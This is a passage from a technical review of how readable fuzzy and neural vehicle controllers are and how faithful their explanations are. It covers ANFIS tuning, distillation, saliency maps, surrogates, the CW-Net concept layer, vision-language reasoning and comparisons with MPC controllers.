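|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Penalties only | 9,873 | 9,036 | 563 |
| Original | With bonus for speed | 9,890 | 8,673 | 543 |
| Learning from the blended command | Penalties only | 9,921 | 9,087 | 668 |
| Learning from the blended command | With bonus for speed | 9,975 | 9,040 | 573 |
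| Blended command, penalty for sudden changes | Penalties only | 9,908 | 9,539 | 760 |
| Blended command, penalty for sudden changes | With bonus for speed | 9,951 | 9,686 | 649 |

Only 6 to 8% of the weight sets that produced smooth driving in training passed all 697 tests, which is a strict requirement. The controllers using these weight sets all contain the same 20 sentences, so a reader cannot tell from the sentences which controllers passed.

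The weights are more informative. In the examples that Ishihara and Igarashi plot, the weights rose for the rules that call for strong acceleration when the gap is long and the car slow, and for strong braking when the gap is short and the car fast. They fell for the two opposite rules. An inspector could check this quickly. However, the examples are the fastest of the successful weight sets, so they do not show whether the weights in the failed sets looked less sensible.

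Some weights could also mislead someone inspecting the rules. The original method made large changes to the weights of the ten rules for less clear-cut situations (a long gap at high speed and a short gap at low speed), even though these rules seemed unimportant for control. The two improved methods kept those weights near their starting value of 0.05, so a large change in weight was a better sign that a rule mattered.

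### The "myth of interpretability"

Hüllermeier accepts that people can understand small rule bases written by an expert. In one of his examples, a textile expert uses eight rules to relate the colour of dyed polyester to temperature, time and dye concentration. But he calls it a myth that this advantage carries over to rules learned from data.

Part of his argument is that an accurate model with many inputs needs a great many rules. These rules interact, sometimes through weights and complicated methods of combining them, which makes the model hard to understand. The two-rule example above suggests that even a tiny rule base can be hard to understand after tuning.

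He also doubts that the labels fit the learned sets. An algorithm shapes its sets to make predictions accurate, and a few outliers in the data can shift them. Nobody has shown that an ordinary word fits the resulting set, or that different users would understand the word in the same way. This makes the model hard to present, because the curves give the user too much technical detail, while anyone who shows only the words is assuming that they fit.

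Finally, an expert who writes the rules herself produces a model close to what she already has in mind. When an algorithm writes them, she has to work out what the model means like anybody else.

Hüllermeier concludes that current methods for learning fuzzy models produce models that are no more interpretable than other kinds, and often less so. Elsewhere in the essay, he notes that a Takagi-Sugeno system with Gaussian sets is more or less the same function as a radial basis function network, a type of neural network. If both contain the same numbers and do the same arithmetic, the fuzzy version can be easier to read only because of its verbal labels, and only if those labels are accurate.

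This claim is too strong to apply to all learned fuzzy systems. The speed controller has learned weights, yet a reader can find its most dangerous rule and check how much influence it has after training. Hüllermeier also offers arguments rather than tests with readers. Still, anyone who claims that a particular learned rule base is readable needs to show it, and printing the rules as IF-THEN sentences is not enough.

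### How far constraints help

One reply is to keep the sets apart during training. Khaled and colleagues add a third pass to the ANFIS cycle, which pushes neighbouring sets towards a chosen separation

*D* = √((difference in centres)² + (difference in widths)²).

The method consistently reached the chosen separation and kept competitive accuracy in about 5,000 experiments on nine public datasets, none of which involved a driving controller.

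Separating the sets would not be enough to fix the two-rule example. If 20 metres counts as a distance of 1, tuning reduced *D* from 1 to 0.2. Khaled and colleagues mention that researchers have used thresholds above about 0.4, which would be 8 metres here. With the centres that far apart, at −14 and −6, least squares still makes the conclusion for Right an acceleration of 1.21 m/s², because the constraint applies only to the sets. A penalty on large conclusions would help.

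A stricter solution is not to tune the sets at all. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, predicted how much water passes through a desalination membrane. They used expert knowledge to reduce the inputs to three, gave each input fixed sets for low, medium and high, and removed the rarely active rules from the resulting 27. Only the rules' conclusions were learned from the data. The accuracy was comparable to that of systems that learned their sets by clustering. The conclusions were still linear formulas, so this approach protects the readability of the IF part of a rule better than that of the THEN part.

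Keeping the sets fixed may reduce a driving controller's accuracy only slightly. In the two-rule example, the first row of the table shows an error of 0.043 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. A designer can also allow limited tuning. *Hierarchical Rule-Base Reduction Based ANFIS With Online Optimization Through DDPG* describes a path-following controller with symmetrical sets, which leave fewer numbers to train. Reinforcement learning on a small wheeled robot reduced the controller's average error from 0.88 metres to 0.087, typically within 6 to 10 training runs.

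Limiting the number and length of rules addresses the objection about size. *KANFIS* (2026) warns that unconstrained training produces redundant rules with too many conditions, so it penalises overlapping rules and aims for two or three conditions in each. But simplification can also make a model perform worse. In *Enhancing Discretionary Lane Change Decision Models Based On Fuzzy Inference Systems*, Yahyazadeh Rineh (2025) cut the number of fuzzy sets for relative speed in a lane-changing model from six to four with little effect on its decisions, but cutting it to two clearly hurt performance.

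The remaining reply is to let an expert write the rules and use data only to set the numbers in them. Hüllermeier himself describes this approach and reports that it worked for the polyester dyeing. It is most useful when data are scarce. However, if an expert's rule is wrong, the algorithm may be unable to find the best model, and he expects purely data-driven models to be more accurate when data are plentiful.

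For a controller with two or three physical inputs, these measures together resolve most of his objections. An engineer could fix the six points that define the sets of a nine-rule distance controller, let an algorithm learn the nine accelerations, and require them to rise along every row and column. A reader could then repeat every check that works on a hand-written table, but would still have to search the recordings to find out why a cell contains −1.7 instead of −1.5. The measures help much less with decisions that depend on several surrounding vehicles over several seconds, because the many inputs again make the rule base too large to read easily.

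### Fuzzy networks for lane changing

Lane changing is such a decision, and researchers have combined fuzzy rules with deep neural networks to handle it. *Social Cascade FNN* (2023), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, combined a fuzzy neural network that learns from sequences of recorded driving with a "social pooling" layer, which extracts the interactions among vehicles. The combined model outperformed earlier methods on two public datasets and produced decision rules as well as decisions.

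Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Lane-Change*, went further with POCR-FNN, short for policy-oriented contextual-reasoning fuzzy neural network. It has three main parts:

- A driving-style classifier learns separate membership functions for different styles, taking account of psychological factors such as risk tolerance and urgency.
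- An interaction module estimates "traffic tension" from how strongly the vehicles affect each other and how risky the surroundings are.
- A decision stage joins fuzzy logic to a deep policy network, so that a person can trace a decision to rules.

A person can read the membership functions and the rules. The policy network is an ordinary deep component, and attaching fuzzy rules does not make its weights easier to read. Like the "risk" score discussed earlier, traffic tension is only partly readable, because it has a suggestive name but no physical unit. Chen and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance on several public highway and urban datasets and a significant improvement in interpretability. Tracing a decision to a rule helps accident investigation, but it explains the decision only as far back as the scores that activated the rule.

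What the rules can explain depends on where the deep layers sit. *An intelligent lane changing behavior prediction* first uses hand-written fuzzy rules to turn the driving environment into a "lane-changing feasibility", which a recurrent neural network then combines with the vehicle's trajectory to predict lane changes. A reader can check the feasibility but not how the network uses it. In *Research on a Lane-Changing Model With Advance Decision-Making Function*, Liu and Jin (2026) use a fuzzy system for the primary decision, and a recurrent network together with another fuzzy system for changing lanes early. On recorded traffic, 90% of their model's decisions were correct. An engineer could examine the primary decision without first understanding the network.

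Fuzzy rules are harder to read when a neural network processes their inputs first. In *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a neural network transforms the inputs before they reach the fuzzy sets, so "low" describes a feature learned by the network. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (2026) uses eight inputs for its fuzzy controller and a learned world model for predictions. The controller decides on communication and perception between vehicles, not steering. Its designers supply the initial rules, but training can change the centres and widths of the fuzzy sets and the rules' conclusions.

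### Copying a neural network into a few rules

Researchers can also train a neural network first and then transfer its behaviour to a small fuzzy rule base, a process called distillation. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Gevaert, Peck and Saeys, 2022) does this for three standard simulated tasks. The neural network was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the one with the highest estimate.

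A clustering algorithm first places the student's fuzzy sets, using situations the teacher has encountered. The student then acts in the simulator, with an occasional random action, and the teacher supplies estimates for every situation the student reaches. Training makes the student's preferences among the actions resemble the teacher's. Learning on the student's own runs matters because its mistakes lead to situations the teacher might never enter.

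The distilled rules at first contained many nearly identical sets, the same fault as in the two-rule example. Gevaert and colleagues merged two sets if their shared area was more than 95% of their combined area. They also gave every condition an importance weight and deleted conditions with a weight below 0.01. The merging threshold still lets sets with substantial overlap remain separate. The two sets centred at −12 and −8 metres share about 73% of their combined area, so they would not have been merged.

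| Task | Inputs | Actions | Fuzzy rules | Result over 50 distillations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 | 2 | Nearly matched the teacher |
| Rock a weak car up a hill | 2 | 3 | 2 | Nearly matched the teacher, with more variation |
| Land a spacecraft | 8, of which 6 used | 4 | 4 or 6 | Four rules matched the teacher in about half the cases, six more consistently |

Fuzzy controllers of the same size that learned directly from reward failed on all three tasks, and doubling or tripling the number of rules did not help. Two rules were enough for the first two tasks, so the failure came from the training method.

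The hill-climbing controller is readable in a strong sense. Distillation removed the car's position from both rules and left only its velocity. The conclusions are the estimated values of pushing left, not pushing and pushing right:

| Rule | Push left | No push | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First velocity set | 4.61 | 0.47 | −9.53 |
| Second velocity set | −0.42 | −0.50 | 2.62 |

In both rules, pushing left has a higher value than not pushing, so the same is true of every blend of them. A reader can therefore prove that this controller never chooses "no push", but can't reliably predict its action from the stronger rule alone. The controller switches from left to right only when the first rule's share of the total strength drops below about 18%, so it still pushes left in many cases where the second rule is much stronger.

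The spacecraft controller was already harder to understand. Its rules showed that vertical speed and rotation mattered most, but Gevaert and colleagues could not easily summarise its whole policy. They also had to leave out two inputs that take only the values 0 and 1, because the algorithm built useless fuzzy sets for them.

Driving differs from these tasks in ways that affect readability. The simulator supplies a few exact, named quantities, whereas a car's computer has to estimate its surroundings from sensors. Gevaert and colleagues stress that fuzzy rules make sense only for meaningful inputs, which excludes raw pixels. The controllers choose among at most four actions, while a car needs smooth steering and braking. The tasks also have no other road users who react to the controller, and after a crash the controller can try again. Gevaert and colleagues themselves call the tasks toy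 environments, though they expect the method to work for robots and other real control systems.

Later work on distilling neural controllers into readable ones has mostly been tested on problems of this size. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) divides situations into regions, each with its own linear controller, and tests the method on a simple navigation grid and one control task. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) matched a neural teacher with a shallow decision tree, again on the task of balancing a pendulum.

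## How are neural driving controllers explained, and are the explanations true to the controller?

Distillation replaces a neural controller with one that people can read. If the network is kept, engineers have to add something to explain its decisions, such as a heat map, a simpler model, a layer of named concepts or a sentence. Any of these can look sensible and still misrepresent how the network reached its decision. A faithful explanation identifies what caused the decision, and the most direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes.

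### Heat maps over the camera image

A heat map overlaid on the camera image highlights the pixels a network supposedly relied on. An early example is from NVIDIA's PilotNet, a network that learned from recorded human driving to turn a camera image directly into a steering command. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski and colleagues computed its heat maps from the network's internal layers. Each layer produces a stack of small grids, whose high values mark where that layer detected a pattern. The method averages each stack into one grid. It then enlarges the last and coarsest grid to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this until the result is as large as the camera image. Because the grids are multiplied, a region stays bright only if it was active in every layer.

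The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars. Bojarski and colleagues then tested the maps by shifting parts of the image sideways. Shifting only the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together contained most of what the network used to steer, but it doesn't show which highlighted objects mattered at a particular moment.

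In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) masked the bright regions of the attention map one at a time and kept only those whose removal changed the network's output. Removing some regions did not change the output, so brightness alone did not prove that a region influenced it.

Another kind of heat map, the sensitivity map, colours each pixel according to how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Applying the same measure to the two inputs of the nine-rule distance controller shows how it can fail. When the car is 40 metres too close and closing at 10 m/s, the controller is already braking at its maximum, so a small change in either input has no effect. A sensitivity map would therefore give both inputs zero importance, although they are the only reason the car is braking.

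Some heat maps depend little on the network they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers. Several methods then produced very different maps, as they should, but others produced nearly the same maps as before. The insensitive methods behaved much like edge detectors, which trace outlines in any picture. This is a particular danger in driving. Lane markings and cars have strong outlines and are also where people expect a good driver to look, so such a map could look convincing even if the network had learned nothing.

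A heat map also shows only where the network looked. If it highlights a cyclist, the network may have recognised a cyclist, mistaken the bicycle for a pole, or used it to judge where the road ends. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) examined researchers' explanations of game-playing networks based on such maps, and tested some by altering the game. It concluded that heat maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Those hypotheses can still be valuable. In an example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a network can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and may learn to brake when the light is on instead of for pedestrians. An engineer who saw that light highlighted on a heat map would have good reason to cover it and test the network again.

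### Surrogates and the limits of a good fit

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate a controller, which still drives the vehicle. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a linear formula around a single decision, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Neither needs access to the controller's internals. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) mentions earlier work that combined LIME and SHAP to explain an automated vehicle's control decisions in real time. The paper's own framework uses a Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy system as the surrogate, so it can describe a neural controller in IF-THEN rules.

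The framework can explain one decision, the controller's behaviour around one situation, its behaviour over a larger region, or all of its behaviour. For the broadest level, the software samples situations from the whole range of inputs, records the controller's command in each, and adjusts the fuzzy system until the squared differences are small. Fitting a surrogate around one starting situation takes three steps:

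1. The software samples nearby situations and fits the fuzzy system to the controller's commands there, over about 2,000 rounds of adjustment.
2. It adds samples from the whole range for about 500 more rounds, because the vehicle may soon leave the neighbourhood where it started.
3. It simulates the vehicle twice from the same start, once with the real controller and once with the surrogate. For about 50 rounds, it adjusts the surrogate to bring the two simulated responses closer together while keeping the local fit.

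The third step calculates error as the sum over time of (*x*(*t*) − *x̂*(*t*))², where *x* is a quantity, such as the gap, under the real controller and *x̂* is the same quantity under the surrogate. Yin and colleagues added this step because a surrogate that matches a controller's commands may still make the vehicle behave differently once each command affects the next situation.

A surrogate can fit a neural controller's recorded outputs perfectly and still explain them wrongly. Suppose a neural controller computes 0.075*e* + 0.3*r*, the law from one patch of the nine-rule controller, for every gap error *e* and relative speed *r*. Someone fits a surrogate to recordings in which *e* in metres was always 2.5 times *r* in m/s, as it is at *e* = −5 and *r* = −2. In those recordings, 0.3*r* equals 0.12*e*, so the formula 0.195*e* fits every example. But it attributes all of the braking to the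 gap, while more than 60% of the neural controller's braking at that point comes from the closing speed.

The surrogate would also drive badly. This comparison assumes that the lead car holds its speed, the desired gap stays fixed and the brakes respond at once. Starting from *e* = −5 and *r* = −2, the real controller brings the gap error below 20 centimetres within half a minute. The surrogate would make the car swing between about 6.7 metres too close and 6.7 metres too far back every 14 seconds, without ever settling, because it lacks the part of the control law that damps the swings by braking for the closing speed.

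Sampling in every direction around the starting point, as the framework does, would reveal this fault. So would the simulated comparison, but it covers only the chosen starting situation and requires equations for how the vehicle will respond. In traffic, these equations would have to include the other drivers. Yin and colleagues tested the framework on two systems that are much easier to simulate than a motorway junction: an inverted pendulum and a small wheeled robot (a Turtlebot) avoiding obstacles.

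A surrogate's rules can include only the inputs it receives. If a neural controller brakes in response to the brake lights of the car ahead, a surrogate based on gap and relative speed may still fit well, since brake lights usually come on just before the gap shrinks. Its rules would describe real quantities in plain words but give the wrong reason for braking. They would also fail to match the controller's behavior if a lead car with broken brake lights slowed down.

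The fuzzy surrogate's rules have linear formulas as conclusions, so different sets of formulas can fit the same behaviour equally well, as with the learned distance controller. A good fit therefore does not show which explanation is right. The surrogate can also be larger than the network it explains. With six inputs and three terms for each, its full rule base would have 729 rules with seven coefficients per conclusion, or 5,103 in total. A neural network with six inputs and two layers of 64 units has 4,673 parameters.

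The framework therefore also gives how much each input contributed, and uses a large language model to turn the rules and contributions into a written report. This makes the result easier to use, but an engineer has to check both whether the fuzzy system matches the controller and whether the report matches the fuzzy system.

### Fuzzy rules as the network's last stage

Making the fuzzy rules part of the controller avoids the mismatch between controller and surrogate. *Fuzzy Centered Explainable Network for Reinforcement Learning* (Ou, Chang and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents that learn to play Atari video games. A neural network first turns each frame of the game into a list of numbers, called features, and fuzzy rules then convert the features into a value for each possible action. A list of the active rules, with their strengths and conclusions, is a faithful account of this last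 stage because the rules compute the values themselves rather than imitate another decision-maker.

The features have no names, however, so a person learns nothing from "IF the features are near this rule's centre". Ou and colleagues train a second network, a decoder, to turn features back into pictures. From a rule's centre, the decoder generates a picture of a typical game scene, and the rule becomes "IF the screen looks like this picture THEN these actions have these values". They acknowledge that the explanation depends on the picture and that the decoder has to capture the important parts of the frame. In a game with a small ball, for example, a picture could match almost every pixel and still leave out the ball.

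The way the rules combine features can also mislead a reader. A rule's strength is the average of its membership degrees, whereas the nine-rule controller multiplies them. If a frame matches the rule's centre exactly on 94 of 100 features and not at all on the other six, the rule still has a strength of 0.94, while multiplication would give 0. A frame can therefore strongly activate a rule while differing from the rule's picture in a few features, and those features may be important.

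Ou and colleagues report that the agents played four games well and that people could use the explanations to improve an agent's performance. They report no comparable test on driving. For a car, the design would replace named inputs like "gap" with pictures of traffic scenes, and someone would have to judge what the scenes that activate a rule have in common.

### How CW-Net puts named concepts into a planner

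A concept layer is a layer inside the network that describes features with words instead of pictures. Each number in it stands for something people recognise, such as "close to cyclist", and the network must make its decision from those numbers. Peng added such layers to a pretrained driving model in the University of Virginia thesis *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, and accuracy stayed similar or improved.

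The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the robotaxi company Motional, has had the most thorough test in a real vehicle so far. *Nature* published the study in September 2026. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the method.

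CW-Net modifies a neural planner that learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. The planner receives a description of the scene from the perception system and generates several candidate paths. It turns each combination of scene and path into a list of features, and a final reward layer scores each path for how closely it resembles human driving. The car follows the highest-scoring path.

Kenny and colleagues replaced the reward layer with two new layers. The first, a concept classifier, converts the features into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The second, a new reward layer, scores the path from the concept values alone. They trained the classifier on labelled driving scenes and trained the new reward layer to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. A dashboard shows the concept values for the chosen path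 as percentages.

The change had little effect on driving in closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a large benchmark for planners. Kenny and colleagues report a difference below 1% on every measure, although their table includes one of 1.3%. Two planners with similar average scores can still make different choices in individual situations. CW-Net's explanations are faithful to the modified planner, which drives the car in this design. For the original planner, CW-Net is closer to a surrogate that shares most of that planner's parts.

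The concept values were much less accurate than the driving. On scenes not used in training, the classifier found 77% of the labelled cases on average, but only 23% of its positive results were correct. The average F1 score, which combines these two figures and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.31. For "close to cyclist" it was 0.00. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the published study used a training set of 130 million scenes, and that the size of this set allows CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in many settings. The published supplement still shows classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

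### What the dashboard leaves out

The reward layer receives only the concept values, so every choice between paths must be based on them. This links the explanation to the choice much more strongly than a heat map or a surrogate does, but the highest percentage on the dashboard did not necessarily determine the choice.

Suppose the planner has two candidate paths, driving on and stopping. "Approaching stopped vehicle" has a value of 0.66 for driving on and 0.72 for stopping, while "close to another vehicle" is 0.90 for both. If the reward layer adds the two values, stopping scores 1.62 and driving on scores 1.56, so the planner stops. The dashboard shows 90% for "close to another vehicle", but this concept had no influence on the choice because it added the same amount to both scores. A passenger who saw only the percentages for the chosen path could not know this. The dashboard could fix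 this by showing how much each concept added to the chosen path's score compared with the next best path's. Reporting the strongest rule of a fuzzy controller has the same problem and a similar fix.

The example also shows that the concept values must contain information about more than the scene. A stopped vehicle ahead is there whichever path the car takes, so values that described only the scene would be the same for every path, and the planner could not use them to choose between paths. The planner's choice therefore depends partly on small differences between paths in values that are named after scenes. Researchers call it leakage when a concept value carries information that its name does not suggest.

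The concept layer can explain only how the planner scored the paths. Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth road test because the fault lay in the part of the planner that generates the paths. If every path is bad, the concept values may explain why the car chose the least bad one, but not why the planner generated no better one.

### Three cases on the test track

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a real car on closed courses with an experienced safety driver. They used an experimental planner with known weaknesses, which gave them unexpected behaviour to explain.

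In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them, the value for that concept fell and the car set off again. This supports the dashboard's explanation, though moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. The test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original reward layer instead of feeding the new one. The concept values therefore could not affect the car's decision, so the evidence comes only from how the car responded to being moved.

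In the second case, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with almost the same pattern of speed and concept values. The distances between the patterns with and without the cone were 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. This shows that the cone was not the cause. An engineer could test directly whether the concept caused the stops by holding its value at zero inside the network and seeing whether the car drove on.

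In the most worrying case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing this, the driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The team later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and only a rule-based backup system stopped the car. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) also attributes the braking to a safety backup.

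The driver was right to be more careful, but the dashboard had not explained the stop. It showed that one concept was inactive, but the cause was outside the planner. With an F1 score of 0.00, the classifier would probably have missed most other cyclists too. A low value could have meant that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or that this concept did not work, and it took a separate investigation to find out which. People would have had to read this car's hand-written backup rules to learn why it stopped.

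### A true cause that is false of the road

In the cone case, the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the car to brake even though there was no stopped vehicle. The concept's value is a number inside the planner, and when it is high, the reward layer favours stopping whether or not a vehicle is there. An explanation that left out the mistaken concept and said the road was clear would describe the road accurately but would not explain why the car braked.

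A fuzzy controller can make the same kind of mistake. If the radar reports a gap of 15 metres when the real gap is 50, the rule for a short gap does cause the braking, even though the gap is not short. An engineer can trace that error to the radar in a minute, whereas CW-Net's concept value comes from millions of examples and a neural network that people can't read. Kenny and colleagues write that CW-Net can explain a stop by the scene's similarity to training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but cannot explain why it found the scene similar.

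Kenny and colleagues' earlier method, which compared a scene with particular examples from the training data, could have helped here. An engineer who saw the closest example might have noticed a similar kerb or the same angle of road. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining examples with general concepts. Even then, the engineer would have to guess which similarity mattered and test the guess by changing the scene.

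### Did the explanations help people?

The first version of the CW-Net study included an online experiment in which 120 people saw simulations of the key events from the three track cases. One group received the CW-Net explanation and the other received a generic one. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief, such as that the cone had stopped the car. Average agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference of about 1.6 times the typical spread within the groups.

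The experiment shows that people accepted the correction, but it was not designed to test whether they could recognise a false explanation, because every CW-Net explanation in it pointed away from a belief the researchers already knew was wrong. Participants might have changed their minds just as readily if a display with the same percentages had been wrong. This matters for a classifier whose positive results were correct only 23% of the time.

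The published study also tested prediction. The Rundown describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another with 99 participants that compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. In both, the concepts helped people predict behaviour, and in the larger study this included surprising events. The recordings for the larger study came from public roads with a person driving, so the concept values did not cause the car's movements. The result is therefore better evidence that the concepts are informative than that they are faithful.

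The Rundown also reports limits that the researchers list on their project page. They regard CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in few situations and on one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. None of the studies measured whether the explanations prevent crashes.

### Reasons in words

Some driving models produce a sentence along with a path, such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross". These are the easiest explanations to read, but a network can produce a good sentence without using it to drive. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim and colleagues (2018) drew an early distinction between explanations based on the controller's internal state and rationalisations, which merely sound right for the scene. They trained their text generator to attend to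 the same regions of the image as the controller. This ties the text more closely to the controller, but the two may still use the same region differently.

Newer systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. DriveBench, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues (2025), tests whether these models' answers about driving scenes depend on the images. The researchers tested 12 models on about 20,000 questions in 17 settings, including clear images, damaged images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers even when the image was badly damaged or missing, because they could rely on general knowledge and hints in the question. For example, a model with no image can still write that it is slowing for traffic at a junction, because drivers often do. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image. The benchmark tests only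 answers to questions, so it does not measure whether a model's text matches its own steering.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) examined the link between text and driving more directly. They trained models to write out their reasoning and then plan a path. Removing the information about the car's own motion and its route made the plans much worse, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. They suggest that the reasoning is largely a by-product of training and does not determine the plan. However, the result shows only that the models could plan about as well without the text. They might still have used it when it was there, which could be tested by altering the text and checking whether the path changed.

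*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short chain of causes before it produces a path. Part of its training converts the path into simple actions, such as slowing down or moving left, and rewards the model if these match the actions in the text. NVIDIA reports that training with rewards improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. It released a model from this family openly in January 2026, so outside researchers can run their own tests.

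Agreement between the explanation and the car's action matters, because a car that announces a stop and then accelerates is dangerous and confusing. But an explanation can match the action without being faithful to the controller. If the text reads "slowing down for the pedestrian" and the car slows down, the two agree even if the model was reacting to a red light behind the pedestrian. The error would become visible only when the light was green and the pedestrian was still there. Tomov similarly objects that natural-language explanations may be understandable but inaccurate.

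*What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 people, found that participants rated a car's driving ability lower when its explanations were wrong, even though the driving was identical.

A direct test would be to change "the light is red" to "the light is green" in the model's reasoning, leave the camera image unchanged, and see whether the path changes. If it does not, the sentence about the light was not the cause. If the car drives through the red light, the sentence was a cause, but the car is less safe than one that checks the image again. Forcing a model to act on its stated reasoning makes its explanations more faithful, but it also means that any mistake in that reasoning can cause a driving error.

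## Which controllers drive better, and which do people understand better?

Engineers who keep a neural controller and then try to explain it assume that it drives better than a controller people could read directly. A few studies have tested this assumption on the small tasks that fuzzy controllers handle, by running different controllers in the same vehicle. Fewer studies have tested whether people understand readable controllers better, and some of their results cast doubt on the benefits of readability.

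### Four controllers in one buggy

*Comparative Analysis of Fuzzy-Neural Network Implementations on an Autonomous Electric Vehicle* (Ramoso and Ramos, 2021) compared four controllers on a 2.3-metre electric buggy at the University of the Philippines. All four used the same sensors, motors and microcontroller, and calculated an acceleration from the error in the gap and the relative speed. The fuzzy controller had 25 rules, each giving one of five fixed accelerations. The neural network had two layers of five units, with 51 weights and offsets in total. Two hybrids kept the conditions of the 25 rules but replaced defuzzification with one or two neural network layers. The network parts learned from 2,744 data points recorded from seven drivers of electric tricycles.

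Ramoso and Ramos designed the controllers to follow another vehicle, but in the road tests the buggy only had to stop before a fixed obstacle, 8 metres along a 10-metre track. They trained each network in several ways and brought four versions of each indoors, then one version of each outdoors:

| Controller | Indoor result | Successful outdoor runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | Stopped correctly | 4 of 4 |
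| Hybrid, one layer | 3 versions stopped too close, 1 failed | 7 of 8 |
| Hybrid, two layers | 3 versions stopped too close, 1 failed | 6 of 6, plus 2 invalid runs |
| Neural network | All 4 versions failed | 4 of 8 |

The neural network did worst. Indoors, three of its four versions never slowed the buggy, although all four had passed simulated tests. Outdoors, the lidar detected the obstacle, but the network kept accelerating the buggy. Ramoso and Ramos suspect that the network had too few units or that delays in the sensors and motors disrupted its control. The network was tiny, with 51 parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about neural controllers in general.

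The fuzzy controller always stopped in time, but it gave an unpleasant ride and jerked even when the buggy was standing still. The team ended its outdoor tests after four runs because the throttle had become unstable. These problems are not visible in the rule table, where all 40 pairs of neighbouring cells are in the right order and the middle cell specifies no change in speed.

The two-layer hybrid gave the smoothest ride. A person can still read the conditions of its rules but not their conclusions, which are encoded in about a thousand weights if its layers are fully connected. The controller that drove best of the four was therefore much harder to read than the fuzzy controller. There were too few runs to settle the ranking, though. If this hybrid and the neural network were equally reliable, the neural network would still have all four of the failures in their 14 valid runs about 7%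 of the time.

### Fuzzy rules against a cost function

Model predictive control (MPC) is an alternative to both fuzzy and learned controllers. It uses equations of motion to predict what will happen over the next second or two and searches for the series of accelerations that minimizes a cost function, a formula in which the engineer sets how much each kind of error matters. It applies the first acceleration, then starts again.

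In *Comparison of Fuzzy Logic Control and Model Predictive Control*, Shaout, Ahmad and Osborn (2024) tested an MPC controller and two fuzzy controllers for ACC on the same simulated car. The basic fuzzy controller used the gap, the relative speed and the speed error. The improved one also used the lead car's acceleration and had four extra rules for emergency braking.

| Scenario | Basic fuzzy | Improved fuzzy | MPC |
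|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car speeds up and slows down | Kept the gap, with a jolt on returning to cruise control | Same | Kept the gap smoothly |
| Another car cuts in | Smooth | Smooth | Jerky, overshot the right gap |
| Lead car 12 m ahead brakes suddenly at 50 km/h | Failed to brake | Stopped fastest | Stopped, but too far back, then moved forward |

The improved fuzzy controller was the only one to pass all three tests. But Shaout and colleagues had added rules to it specifically for emergencies, while the MPC controller used the same weights throughout. They think adjusting those weights to each situation would improve the MPC controller, so they don't claim outright that fuzzy control is better.

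People can read both designs, but fuzzy rules show the controller's actions, while the MPC cost function shows its priorities. The cost function gives a weight of 5 to errors in the gap, 5 to errors in speed, 1 to acceleration and 10 to changes in the command. Shaout and colleagues explain the jerky response to the car cutting in by the heavy weight on gap errors, which makes the controller correct them violently. An engineer can also see that the controller may never brake harder than 0.61 g, or about 6 m/s². But nobody could work out the command for a particular gap and speed from the weights without running the search.

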